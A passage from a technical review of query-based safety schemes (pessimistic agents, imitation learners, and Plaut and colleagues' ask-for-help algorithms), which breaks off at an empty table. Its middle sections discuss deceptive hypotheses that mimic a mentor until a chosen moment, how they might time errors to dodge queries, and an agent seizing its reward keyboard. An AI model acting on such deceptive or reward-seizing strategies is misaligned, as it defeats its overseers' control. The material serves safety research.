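In the previous section's example, where the nth doomsday model predicts zero reward from step n onwards, the agent queries β/(1 − β) times before it stops for good. With 1 − β = 4.8 × 10⁻⁹, that is about 210 million queries, which would take more than six years at one per second.

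Theorem 11 relies on the agent having a zero-reward model for every event as easy to check as "step n has arrived", which a program can check by counting. The agent's hypotheses therefore include a doomsday model for every n. When step n arrives, any action by the agent causes the event, so the agent can avoid this only by leaving the action to the mentor.

Two statements therefore hold for the same agent:

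- for every β below 1, θ_t tends to 0 with probability 1 as t grows;
- for every finite lifetime of T steps, the probability that the agent queries at all T of them tends to 1 as β approaches 1.

The second follows from the proof of Theorem 11, because a high enough β probably keeps each of the first T doomsday models among the top models until its step arrives. An agent that queries at every step also satisfies Theorem 11 trivially, since the theorem restricts the agent only on steps where it acts alone. A very pessimistic agent may have no such steps in its lifetime.

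In the last row of the table, the designer has set β so that the theorem gives a 1 percent risk for an event that takes 1,000 bits to check. A doomsday model for step n has at least as much prior weight as μ_E if the check for n takes no more than 1,000 bits. Step numbers up to 10²⁸⁰ need fewer than that. The outcomes that keep μ_E among the top models therefore keep each of these doomsday models there too. So with at least 99 percent probability, the agent queries at each of its first 10²⁸⁰ steps. An initial period under the mentor does not help, because it refutes only the doomsdays whose dates have passed.

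A designer could try to leave the doomsday models out. Cohen and Hutter remark that Theorem 11 holds for a set of world-models if, for each model ν in the set and each event E of some chosen kind, the set also contains the version of ν that gives no reward after E. If the chosen kind includes the catastrophe but not the arrival of a date, the argument about dates no longer applies. But the designer must then know enough about the catastrophe to choose the kind, and the theorem was appealing because it required very little such knowledge.

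### How useful is an agent that is pessimistic enough?

Cohen concedes in the forum post that an agent with a β high enough to be safe might never become much better than a human. He also doubts that anyone will find workable approximations that preserve the safety results. These are his main reasons for "pessimism about pessimism".

In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah repeats his worry that a pessimistic agent may always defer to its mentor, and compares pessimism with *impact measures*, which penalise an agent for changing the world too much. Neither approach depends on knowing what people value, and he is unsure whether any such approach can rule out all catastrophes and still be useful enough to replace other AI techniques. But he thinks people underrate the idea that, to avoid catastrophe, AI systems may only need to avoid wild, high-impact actions in new situations, and he sees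 risk aversion as one way to achieve this.

The doomsday models support Shah's worry for any finite lifetime, at least when the designer takes β from Theorem 11. They do not show that every useful level of pessimism is unsafe. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that an agent with β = 0.99 would do better than a human mentor. They suggest, hesitantly, that people "very often" fail to notice and exploit patterns that are 99 percent likely to be real on the evidence they have, and they expect the agent to exploit such patterns. But the β from Theorem 11 is about 0.999999995 even in the mildest row of the table, so the same argument would work there only if people also missed patterns that are nearly that certain.

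A lower β may be enough to avoid one danger. Suppose an agent's operators type its rewards on a keyboard. The agent considers two hypotheses that have fit the data equally well so far: that the reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and that it depends only on which keys someone presses. An agent that mostly believes the keyboard hypothesis and simply maximises expected reward might gain by seizing the keyboard, and Cohen and Hutter fear that keeping it could mean taking control of much else.

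If the keyboard hypothesis has a weight of 0.7 and the satisfaction hypothesis 0.2, an agent with β = 0.5 plans with the keyboard hypothesis alone. At β = 0.95, it must consider both, and under the satisfaction hypothesis a seizure earns little because the operators would be unhappy. The agent then has reason to keep the operators satisfied, which does well under both hypotheses.

Cohen's intuition is that this takes a much lower β than is needed to get a small bound on the risk of everyone's death from Theorem 11. The argument works only if the satisfaction hypothesis has enough weight to be among the top models. Cohen and Hutter offer it as a motivation for pessimism and do not claim that it settles the matter.

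## The imitating agent: asking when plausible models of the mentor disagree

The agent in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* needs hypotheses only about its mentor, whereas the pessimistic agent needs hypotheses about the whole world to judge what could go wrong. The imitating agent receives no reward and tries to choose each action with the same probability as the mentor would. It cannot be expected to outperform its mentor, but Cohen and colleagues bound its queries over its whole lifetime, with explicit constants, rather than only in the limit.

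### The rule for asking

The agent starts with a countable set of mentor-models, such as every policy a program can compute in linear time. A model may choose at random and may depend on the whole history. The designer also sets a number α between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It ranks the mentor-models by posterior weight. A model is a *top model* if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it.
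2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any top model gives, and it takes the action with that probability.
3. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. The agent queries with the probability left over.

In symbols,

θ_t = 1 − Σ over actions a of [min over top models π of π(a | h_t)].

Suppose the mentor can go left or right, and there are two top models. The first gives left a probability of 0.7 and right 0.3, and the second gives each 0.5. The agent takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, so it goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.3 and queries with the remaining probability, θ = 0.2. If both models gave each action 0.5, θ would be 0, because the agent could imitate the mentor by choosing at random with those probabilities, even though it couldn't predict which way the mentor would go.

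Now suppose the first model is true, both models start with a weight of 1/2, and α is 0.01. The second model stops being a top model when its weight falls below 0.01. This typically takes about 60 queries over about 300 steps, after which θ stays at 0. With bad luck, the agent may instead drop the true model and imitate the wrong policy forever.

Theorem 2 limits this risk. If the true mentor-model has prior weight w, then with probability at least 1 − α/w it is a top model at every step. In the example, the risk is at most 2 percent. The bound holds because a model whose weight is above α is always a top model, and the gambler argument shows that the true model's weight has at most an α/w chance of ever falling to α. The pessimistic agent has no such guarantee, since the true world-model can stay outside its top models forever.

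Cohen and colleagues advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, but they offer no general method for estimating w, which the designer has to do without knowing the true policy. A smaller α also makes the agent consult more models, up to 1/α of them.

The agent was tested on an invented job at a travel agency, where the mentor sends restaurant requests for three fussy clients. Each request consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the mentor says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which makes 3¹², or 531,441, possible mentor-models. A client quits if the requests so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the client's own. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the agent queried the mentor an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in 20 runs. Three steps in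 eight called for a request, so the mentor handled about 4 percent of those requests.

After 1,000 steps, the agent's top models assigned probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44 to one request for the second client. The agent was cautious and made that request by itself with the lowest of these probabilities, 0.11.

### How many queries the bound allows

Theorem 1 states that, if |A| is the number of actions,

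expected sum of θ_t³ over all steps ≤ S, where S = (|A|/α³) × (24/w + 12).

The proof begins with an easier problem, in which the learner sees every outcome. The learner averages the predictions of the n highest-ranked models, weighted by their posteriors. Cohen and colleagues show that the expected squared errors of this average add up to at most 6/w + 3 over an infinite lifetime. The average over the top n models differs from the average over the top n − 1 only through the nth model. If both averages are accurate and the nth model has at least a share α of the weight in the first, its predictions must be accurate too. Bounding the nth model's error from the errors of the averages means dividing by α, or by α² for squared errors, and summing over up to 1/α models adds another factor, which accounts for the α³. Top models that are all close to the truth are also close to each other, so the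 squares of the leftover probability have a finite sum.

The imitator, however, sees the mentor's choice only when it queries. A disagreement of size θ_t produces evidence with probability θ_t, so the argument bounds θ_t² × θ_t = θ_t³.

A bare limit would allow θ_t to fall as slowly as 1/ln t, which is still 7 percent after a million steps and 3.6 percent after a trillion. The cubes of that schedule have an infinite sum, so Theorem 1 rules it out. The theorem also limits how long the agent can go on asking often, because the expected number of steps with θ_t of at least 0.1 is at most 1,000 × S. By a standard inequality (Hölder's), it follows that

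expected queries in the first T steps ≤ S^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

If the agent runs a thousand times longer, this bound on queries rises a hundredfold, so the permitted query rate falls to a tenth of what it was. The same agent satisfies the bound for every horizon T, whereas Kosoy's agent has to be tuned to one horizon.

The constants are enormous, though. The limit on queries is below T only once T exceeds S.

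| | Two models | Travel agency |
|---|---|---|
| Prior weight of the truth, w | 1/2 | 1/531,441 |
| α | 0.01 | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Largest risk of dropping the truth, α/w | 2 percent | 5 in a billion |
| S | 1.2 × 10⁸ | 2.2 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Typical number of queries | about 60 | 487 in 32,768 steps |

The travel agency column assumes equal prior weights. Because α has to be smaller than w, S grows roughly as 1/w⁴, so halving w makes S about 16 times larger. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and don't know whether a better proof would remove it. As with the pessimistic agent, an initial period under the mentor usually makes w much larger. The exception is a set of models that each differ from the truth at a single step, one at step 1, another at step 2 and so on, because each query then refutes only one of them.

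### Events that are unlikely under the mentor

Imitation is meant to make events unfold roughly as they would have with the mentor in charge. For this, Cohen and colleagues assume a *fair* setting, in which neither the environment nor the mentor reacts to whether the agent or the mentor chose an action.

While the true model is a top model, the agent never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the mentor would. Queries add θ_t times the mentor's probability, so the total probability of any action is at most (1 + θ_t) times the mentor's. In the example with left and right, the mentor goes right with probability 0.3 and θ_t is 0.2, so the total probability of going right is 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, which is 1.2 times the mentor's.

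This result is strong for disasters that take only one action. If the mentor has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of pulling a fatal lever at any step, the agent's chance is at most two in a billion. Over a million steps, that adds up to at most 0.2 percent, plus the risk α/w of dropping the truth. Cohen asked Kosoy about this case in the comments on the forum post about the paper. Kosoy confirmed that her 2019 theorem does not cover it, but thought it would be easy to extend to mentors whose chance of an unsafe action is far below ε.

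If a disaster takes many actions, the factors multiply. Going right 20 times in a row has a probability of 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ under the mentor, but is 38 times as likely under the agent if θ stays at 0.2 throughout. Theorem 5 covers events of any length. Let b be the probability that the mentor, acting alone, would bring about a bad event within T steps, and let R = T²S/(27b). Then the probability that the event happens under the agent while the truth remains a top model is at most

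T²S / (ln R − 3 ln ln(1 + R^(1/3)))³.

This tends to 0 as b does, but only about as fast as 1/(ln(1/b))³. The proof has to cover the worst case, in which the bad event occurs exactly in the rare histories where the models keep disagreeing for an unusually long time.

The last step of the proof shows that the bound can be below 1 only if b is smaller than e to the power −(T²S)^(1/3). With two models and T = 1,000, b must be below about 10⁻²¹⁰⁰⁰. But even the least likely sequence of 1,000 choices by this mentor has a probability of 0.3¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁵²³. If the mentor's choices are the only source of chance, the theorem gives no useful bound on any event that could happen in the first 69 million steps. At any realistic scale, the step-by-step inequality is more informative than the theorem.

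### Hypotheses that behave well until a chosen moment

Michael Cohen presented the work on the AI Alignment Forum as *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). The title refers to the worry that any learner searching a large set of hypotheses might find some that predict the mentor well because they simulate an agent with goals of its own. In the comments, Rohin Shah gives the example of a hypothesis that simulates an alien civilisation. The aliens realise that they are in a simulation and predict the mentor accurately so that the learner comes to trust the hypothesis. Then, when it suits them, they predict something false, and the learner acts on it. Commenters call such hypotheses treacherous, malign or deceptive.

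The imitator is protected because it gives each action the lowest probability that any of its top models assigns to it. While the true model is among the top models, an action that the mentor would never take gets probability 0, so the agent can't take it by itself. The disagreement between the true model and a deceptive one leads to a query, and the mentor's answer refutes the deceptive model.

Koen Holtman looked for a counterexample. He imagined ten billion equally weighted policies, one of which is the mentor's. All the others imitate the mentor perfectly until the mentor is distracted, and then agree on an action that kills the mentor. With α = 10⁻⁴, only 10,000 of the tied policies can be top models, so the true one is probably missing and the attack succeeds. With α = 10⁻¹¹, all ten billion are top models, and the agent asks the mentor instead. Holtman concluded that the agent's safety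 depends largely on how the top models are defined. Theorem 2 requires α to be smaller than w, a condition that only his second case meets.

Evan Hubinger suggested that deceptive hypotheses might cooperate by all mimicking the truth until it was no longer a top model, and only then trying to deceive the agent together. Cohen answered that the truth never drops out of the top models if α is low enough, because hypotheses that make the same predictions as the truth gain no weight relative to it, however long they do so. He said it was still an open question how long the agent would take to stop asking often, since every attempted deception by a hypothesis with enough weight triggers a query.

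### How many queries deception could force

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had described a hard case in the first comment. There are N hypotheses about a mentor who never acts at random, and N decisions. On most decisions, one false hypothesis predicts the wrong action and all the others predict the right one. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the false hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action and only the true one predicts the right action. Exactly one hypothesis disagrees with the rest every time, so the agent has to ask every time, which takes about 1/w queries. Christiano thought that for a realistic model of a person, w was probably below 2 to the power −10¹⁴.

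Cohen accepted the conclusion and said that the bound he had proved was even worse. But he found the case "pretty preposterous" as a picture of the real world. He argued that, early on, at least half of the models that start with more weight than the truth would mispredict any given observation, such as the text of his own comment. Each query would then roughly double the weight of the truth, so the number of queries needed would grow only with the logarithm of 1/w. The remaining rivals could all predict the mentor and would err only on purpose. From then on, the prior weight of deceptive hypotheses relative to that of the truth is what matters.

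Kosoy sketched a different query rule based on this idea. She assumed that there are two possible actions, that hypotheses make definite predictions, that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, and that all the deceptive hypotheses together have a prior weight of at most ε. At the start, the agent discards every hypothesis with a prior weight below δ. To choose an action, it compares the total prior weight of the surviving hypotheses behind each one. If one action leads by more than ε, or the other has no weight behind it, the agent takes the leading action. Otherwise it asks the mentor.

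While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, a query happens only when the two sides are nearly equal, so the answer eliminates about half of the weight. Later, each query eliminates at least one hypothesis, and at most about ε/δ are left. The total is of order

log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

With δ = 10⁻⁹ and ε = 10⁻⁶, this comes to about 20 + 1,000 queries, ignoring constants, compared with up to a billion in Christiano's hard case. The reduction depends on knowing ε and on assuming that any predictor without deceptive hypotheses is safe.

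Christiano agreed that the sketch settles the question for mentors who don't act at random. For mentors who do, deceptive hypotheses could shift the probabilities slightly instead of making one blatant error, and he expected the count to grow as (ε/δ)², which is a million in this example. Cohen was less sure that the extension would be easy, because probabilities that tend to 0 can still have an infinite sum.

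Christiano and Cohen disagreed most about the size of ε/δ. Christiano said that if a hypothesis takes a trillion bits to write down, it would not be surprising if the intended one were 100 bits longer than an effective deceptive one. Under a prior that halves the weight with each extra bit, the ratio would then be 2¹⁰⁰, and needing queries in proportion to it would be hopeless. Cohen's best guess was that the intended hypothesis is shorter. A deceptive hypothesis has to compute both what the mentor would do and when to deceive, so the part that computes the truth should be simpler than the whole. Christiano objected that a part can be longer than the whole, because a short program may generate a long one and then run it. A simulated person could be the long program. He added that if Cohen's argument worked, a designer could just use the simplest hypothesis and would need no other solution.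 Cohen said that this was his main view, and that he worked on the problem in case he was wrong.

Kosoy first doubted that the ratio could be large unless people were living in a simulation run by deceivers, but later withdrew this objection. She then proposed a prior under which a short description is enough to specify where in the universe the observer is, so that simulations would gain no advantage there. Christiano feared that an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in such a prior. The number of queries deception could force depends almost entirely on the ratio, and nobody in the thread offered a way to measure it.

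They also disagreed about when deceptive hypotheses would err. Cohen expected many of them to err at the same moments, because some moments are far more valuable to an attacker than others, and a single query would then refute them all. Spreading the attempts out would wear down the mentor's patience, but no individual deceiver would benefit from doing so. Christiano replied that a competent deceiver would avoid any moment at which it expected a query. He argued that if the mentor will answer only a billion questions and there are a billion deceivers, the operators must expect a loss at least as bad as the billionth-best opportunity allows. Cohen answered that every moment is observed, because the deceivers commit themselves before the agent decides whether to ask, and it asks whenever one of them dissents. A deceiver could succeed only if the operators lost patience and raised α. Cohen is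 right about the agent as defined, which has no cap on its queries, but Christiano's argument applies once the operators impose one.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) have since defended the optimistic view of imitation more broadly in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They reject six arguments that an advanced learner trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, including one by Christiano and one about deceptive learners by Hubinger and his co-authors. They observe that most of the six involve a subroutine inside the imitator.

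### Could a real learner afford it?

The usual way to train a neural network, stochastic gradient descent, produces one model, not a ranked list. Hubinger compared it to picking the single most probable hypothesis and saw no easy way to extend it to the N most probable. Kosoy suggested training many networks from random starting points and letting them vote. Hubinger replied that networks trained by the same process tend to behave alike. Vlad Mikulik was also concerned that all the networks might make the same mistake at once, in which case the agent would see no disagreement and wouldn't ask for help. Cohen agreed and said he claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

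Abram Demski (2021) reviewed the approach in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*. Requiring agreement among 100 hypotheses takes about 100 times the computation of running one, and more hypotheses would be needed if their failures were correlated. Demski also worried that a lucky rival hypothesis might push the true one out of the list. Theorem 2 limits that risk, but the list can then have up to 1/α members. He estimated that the agent might have to run 10¹⁰⁰ hypotheses to include an exact copy of the mentor, even on the deliberately low assumption that a brain has 100 neurons with ten settings each.

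The objection he considered decisive concerns when the agent asks. A deceptive hypothesis can't make the agent take a forbidden action, but it can trigger a query at any moment by disagreeing with the other hypotheses. Demski's example is a self-driving car that stops to ask just when it has to swerve. The query might also influence the world in a less obvious way that serves the deceptive hypothesis. The theorems exclude both possibilities by assuming that the mentor answers immediately and that the setting is fair. Kosoy's sketch likewise assumes that asking instead of acting never makes safe behaviour unsafe, which she said "can and should be questioned".

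The designer also cannot keep the agent in a protected setting until it has finished asking. Demski points out that if the hypotheses are arbitrary programs of a given length, the wait can be longer than any computable function of that length. Theorem 1 is compatible with this because it limits the sum of the cubes of θ_t but not their timing. A step with θ_t = 1 adds 1 to the sum, whether it comes on the first day or after a trillion steps without a query. Cohen told Christiano that he would judge the agent by the long-run percentage of steps on which it asks. By that standard, a late query matters little, provided a mentor is still available to answer it.

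## Asking for help without a prior: the results of Plaut, Zhu and Russell

The Bayesian agents all start from a weighted list of hypotheses that has to include the truth. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025), Plaut and colleagues describe an agent that has no hypotheses about the world. It asks for help when its situation differs too much from the earlier ones in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. They prove explicit rates for its queries and its risk, and show that no agent can keep both low without certain assumptions.

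### Survival as a product

At each step t, the agent sees an input x_t and either picks an action y_t or queries the mentor. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The product of all the payoffs is therefore the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run.

The benchmark is the mentor, whose policy is π:

regret = ln [product of μ_t(x_t, π(x_t))] − ln [product of μ_t(x_t, y_t)].

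If the mentor would survive with probability 0.90 and the agent with probability 0.891, the regret is about 0.01. Plaut and colleagues also use a simpler additive version, the mentor's total payoff minus the agent's, and prove nearly the same bounds for it.

The agent never sees a payoff, so it learns only from the mentor's answers. Similarly, a driver who gets home safely knows there was no crash, but not how likely one was. The mentor's action must depend only on the current input. The mentor may be imperfect, as long as its payoff always stays above some positive number μ₀. In high-stakes uses, Plaut and colleagues want μ₀ close to 1, and suggest perhaps avoiding applications that lack such a mentor.

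### A distance in place of a prior

An agent that cannot test actions needs another way to judge inputs it has not asked about. Plaut and colleagues avoid Bayesian inference mainly because the posterior is hard to compute, though they say it would be premature to abandon Bayesian inference entirely.

Their substitute is *local generalization*. Inputs are points in a space of n dimensions, and there is a number L such that, for all inputs x and x′ and every step t,

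|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

Both payoffs are for the current input x. The assumption limits how much worse (or better) the payoff can be if the agent copies what the mentor did for x′.

Their example is a spot on an X-ray. If a doctor says that a 3 mm spot is safe to ignore, a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location is probably safe to ignore too. To use invented numbers, suppose L is 0.02 per millimetre and the doctor would order a biopsy for the larger spot, with a payoff of 0.9995. Ignoring the larger spot then has a payoff of at least 0.9995 − 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.9975.

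The risk might instead jump at exactly 3 mm. Plaut and colleagues answer that in that case the two spots are not really similar, and that a better encoding of the X-rays would place them far apart. The agent doesn't need to know the encoding or L, but it must be able to find the distance from a new input to the nearest relevant old one. This distance has to capture much of the knowledge that a Bayesian designer would put into the prior.

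### Why similarity alone is not enough

Local generalization alone does not make rare queries safe. In the construction behind Theorem 4.1, inputs are uniformly random numbers between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The interval is divided into f equal sections, and a coin toss decides which action is right in each. The right action has a payoff of 1. The wrong action's payoff is 1 at the edges of the section and falls to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle. Because the two payoffs are equal at the edges, the right action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization.

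A query reveals the right action for one section and nothing about the others. In sections where it hasn't queried, the agent has to guess, and it is wrong about half the time. Each error carries an average risk of L/(4f).

If there are as many sections as steps, the expected losses come to about T/2 × L/(4T) = L/8, however long the run. If there are too few sections, the agent can ask for help in all of them. Plaut and colleagues therefore set the number of sections, f, to √(QT), where Q is the largest expected number of queries in any world. When Q is sublinear in T, f is far larger than the number of queries but far smaller than the number of steps.

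In an example with L = 1, an agent makes T^(2/3) queries in T steps. Over a million steps, it makes 10,000 queries among 100,000 sections, so at least 90 percent of the sections have no query. It makes about 450,000 errors, which carry an average risk of 2.5 in a million each, and it survives with probability 0.32. Over a trillion steps, it makes 100 million queries among 10 billion sections, and its chance of survival is about 4 in a million. The mentor is certain to survive in both cases.

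In general, the worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to L√(T/(Q + 1)), which increases without bound if Q is sublinear. But the worst-case world is different for each T, with more sections for longer runs. In any one of these worlds, an agent that knew where the sections were could ask once in each and be safe from then on.

### Mentors whose policy can be learned

The remedy is to restrict the mentor's policy to a set that the designer supplies and that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest group of inputs on which the policies in the set can produce every possible pattern of two actions. For example, the policies that brake whenever the speed exceeds some cut-off have VC dimension 1. At any single speed, some of these policies brake and others don't, but given two speeds, none brakes at the lower one and not at the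 higher. In the construction with f sections, the VC dimension is f, which grows with T.

A finite VC dimension is not enough if an opponent can choose each input exactly. In the braking example, the opponent could always present the speed halfway between the highest one known to be safe and the lowest one known to need braking, so the agent would have to guess every time. Plaut and colleagues therefore also require either *σ-smooth* inputs or policies with a finite *Littlestone dimension*. Inputs are σ-smooth if no region of inputs is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes the opponent can force on the best deterministic learner, and it is infinite for cut-offs on a continuous scale.

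The agent still needs local generalization even when the mentor's policy is learnable. Suppose the mentor takes action 1 in one of 100,000 equal sections and action 0 in all the others, and any departure from this is fatal. The VC dimension here is only 2. An agent with 10,000 queries has at least a 90 percent chance of never asking in the special section, though about ten of a million random inputs fall there. If the agent always takes action 0 when it doesn't ask, the first input in that section kills it. If it tries action 1 elsewhere, it almost certainly dies sooner.

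### The algorithm

Before the first step, the designer replaces the set of policies, which may be infinite, with a finite list containing a close match for each. All policies on the list start with equal weight. The designer also chooses a small number ε. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. With probability p = 1/√(εT), it makes a routine query and reduces the weight of every listed policy that disagrees with the mentor's answer.
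2. It selects a policy. After a routine query, this is one that agrees with the mentor if the list contains any. Otherwise the agent draws one at random, in proportion to the weights.
3. It finds the nearest stored input for which the mentor chose the action that this policy recommends. If there is none within a distance of ε^(1/n), the agent lets the mentor act (querying now if it has not already done so) and stores the input with the mentor's answer.
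4. If there is one, it takes the recommended action.

The first two steps are a version of the standard learning method Hedge that Russo and colleagues analysed in 2024. Hedge resembles Bayes' rule applied to mentor-models, but a disagreement lowers a policy's weight without ruling it out. The list can therefore consist of near matches.

The agent will sometimes choose an action the mentor would not have chosen. But the mentor did choose that action for an input at most ε^(1/n) away, so the loss from each such error is at most L × ε^(1/n). The expected number of errors grows roughly as Tε, so the total expected loss grows roughly as T × ε^(1 + 1/n).

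Routine queries come to √(T/ε) on average. Queries about unfamiliar inputs are harder to bound, because a mistaken recommendation can trigger one even when the mentor has already answered for a very similar input. Plaut and colleagues count those queries with the errors. For each action, the inputs in the remaining queries are more than ε^(1/n) apart, so only about 1/ε of them fit into a bounded space.

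If ε shrinks too slowly as T grows, the total risk does not vanish, and if it shrinks as fast as 1/T, the bound on queries is no longer sublinear. Plaut and colleagues set ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)), which lies between these limits. For two actions, Theorem 5.2 then gives

expected regret = O[(dL/(σμ₀)) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T],

expected queries = O[T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) log T + E[Dⁿ])],

where O hides a constant factor, d is the VC or Littlestone dimension, and D is the largest distance between any two inputs. With a finite Littlestone dimension, σ plays no role. With more actions, both bounds increase in proportion to their number.

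### The rates in numbers

For one-dimensional inputs, the proof gives explicit constants. The table assumes a mentor with a single cut-off (d = 1), uniform inputs between 0 and 1, and L = 1. The last column gives a bound on how much more likely a catastrophe is under the agent than under the mentor.

| Steps T | Distance threshold | Routine query probability p | Bound on all queries | Bound on added risk |
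|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 10 percent | 131,000 (13 percent of steps) | 0.14 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 percent | 35 million (3.5 percent) | 0.019 |
| 10¹² | 10⁻⁸ | 1 percent | 10 billion (1 percent) | 0.0023 |

Most of these queries are routine, made at random whether or not the agent is in danger. Their probability p is the same on every step, so θ_t never falls below p. At the end of its run, the million-step agent would still be asking its mentor for help on at least one step in ten.

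Plaut and colleagues note that a standard "doubling trick" removes the need to know T. The agent runs the algorithm for, say, a billion steps, then restarts it for two billion, then four billion, and so on. Its query rate then falls by about 11 percent at each restart. But the added risk accumulates across runs, and the bound on the total is about 0.1 in this example, however many times the agent restarts. The total no longer tends to 0, although the designer can lower it by making the first run longer.

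With a larger L, the bound on the added risk takes more steps to fall. If L = 1,000, a mentor's action can go from safe to fatal over a thousandth of the input range, and the bound returns to 0.14 only after about 10¹⁶ steps.

Plaut and colleagues show that simpler mentors allow better rates. In their second algorithm, for one-dimensional inputs, the agent divides the line into buckets of width T^(−c), with c between 1/2 and 1, and asks once in every bucket it enters. When it has used a bucket T^(1−c) times, it splits the bucket in half and asks again in whichever half has no answer yet. If the mentor's policy divides the line into at most K segments, the agent makes at most (D + 4)T^c queries and has additive regret of at most 2LKT^(1−2c). With one cut-off and c = 3/4, the bounds are 5 billion queries in a trillion steps and an added risk of 4 in a million. These bounds hold even if an opponent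 chooses every input, but the agent needs direct access to the encoding.

### When actions change what comes next

The regret in this model compares the agent with the mentor on the inputs the agent meets. If the agent drives into a dead end without crashing, its regret does not reflect that the mentor would have been somewhere better. Plaut and colleagues ended the paper by asking, as an open problem, whether an agent with only one life can keep both its queries and its lost reward sublinear in a world where its actions have lasting effects.

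Their follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, shows that the answer is yes under certain assumptions. It dates from 2025 and was published in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2026. The setting is a Markov decision process like Kosoy's, but with infinitely many states and no discounting. Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward over T steps minus the agent's, with both starting from the same state. If the agent falls into a trap the mentor would have avoided, the reward it loses on every later step therefore adds to its regret.

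Plaut and colleagues prove the result through a chain of reductions. They start with any algorithm that learns well when it sees the mentor's action at every step. Letting it learn only from randomly timed queries multiplies the bound on its errors by T/k, where k is the expected number of those queries. Adding the rule about unfamiliar states makes the agent avoid catastrophe. The last reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged and shows that it also collects nearly as much reward as the mentor.

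This last step works because the agent never sees its payoffs, so they cannot affect its behaviour. The bound on catastrophe must therefore hold for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including one chosen after the run. The proof uses payoffs that represent the chance of moving into particular sets of states. If these chances differ little between the agent and the mentor, the two end up in similar states. A difference of 1 percent over the whole run can reduce total reward by at most about 1 percent of T, since the reward at each step is at most 1.

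Theorem 10 bounds both the regret and the number of queries by T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to constants and a logarithmic factor in the regret bound. The table compares these bounds with the earlier paper's results.

| Dimensions n | Queries, first paper | Queries, follow-up | Steps before the query rate is 10 percent, first paper | The same, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) | 10⁶ | 10⁴ |
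| 3 | T^(13/14) | T^(7/8) | 10¹⁴ | 10⁸ |
| 10 | T^(41/42) | T^(21/22) | 10⁴² | 10²² |

The agent in the follow-up makes fewer queries by accepting more risk. For n = 1, the bound on catastrophe shrinks as T^(−1/4), compared with T^(−1/3) in the first paper. Plaut and colleagues concede that for large n the bounds are "only barely sublinear". This is because covering a space of many dimensions takes many queries, though they expect that an initial set of recorded examples could reduce the number considerably. The regret exponent matches one that Ortner and Ryabko obtained in 2012 for worlds that have infinitely many states and in which every error is recoverable.

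Local generalization becomes a much stronger assumption here because it now applies to the whole distribution over next states. Differences are measured by total variation, under which two outcomes are completely different even if they are an inch apart. Suppose a car moves without randomness, and the mentor passes an obstacle on the left from one position and on the right from another a millimetre away. The two actions are certain to lead to different places, so the difference is 1, the maximum, and L must be at least 1 per millimetre even if both routes are safe. If the mentor switches sides at an exact boundary, no L is large enough.

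Smoothness also restricts how the world can behave. For example, a wrecked car that stays exactly where it is has only one possible next state. σ-smoothness rules this out unless the reference distribution, which need not be uniform, gives that state a weight of at least σ. The version that assumes a finite Littlestone dimension avoids this problem but excludes mentors who follow a rule as simple as a cut-off on a continuous scale.

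Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs exact distances between states, which they compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and nobody has built such a detector. The agent must also observe the full state and know the set of policies. Using the finite list of policies also takes a lot of computation, since in the first paper it may contain up to 10⁵⁶ entries when d = 10 and ε = 10⁻⁴.

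A more recent paper, *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026), studies the recoverable case. An agent labels a stream of texts or other inputs, represented as points in space. For each input, it either calls a costly expert or guesses and gets no feedback. The inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so a wrong label cannot affect what the agent sees next.

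### Compared with the Bayesian agents

Plaut and his co-authors prove rates that hold in every world satisfying their assumptions and do not depend on the prior weight of the truth. The pessimistic agent has no rate, and the imitating agent's bound depends heavily on that weight. But Plaut and his co-authors still assume a form of realizability, since the mentor's policy must be in the designer's set. That policy must also be fixed and deterministic, whereas the imitating agent can learn from a mentor who chooses at random or changes over time.

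The agent in the follow-up also has no systematic way to do better than its mentor. Unlike Kosoy's agent, it ignores rewards entirely, so it learns mediocre behavior from a mediocre mentor.

The two approaches also leave the designer with similar unknowns. To set β for the pessimistic agent or α for the imitating one, the designer must estimate the prior weight of a hypothesis nobody has identified. Plaut's agent does not need L or σ as inputs, but its bound on risk is proportional to L and, in the smooth case, grows with 1/σ. A designer who cannot estimate L and σ knows how fast the risk falls as the horizon grows, but not whether it is small enough at the horizon the agent will run for.

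## When the truth is missing from the prior

Each of the Bayesian theorems assumes a prior that gives the truth some weight. A designer cannot check this without already knowing the truth. If the assumption fails, the agent may still stop asking for help, and it may be unable to tell from its own beliefs that it stopped too soon.

### What each theorem needs

| Result | What the prior must contain |
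|---|---|
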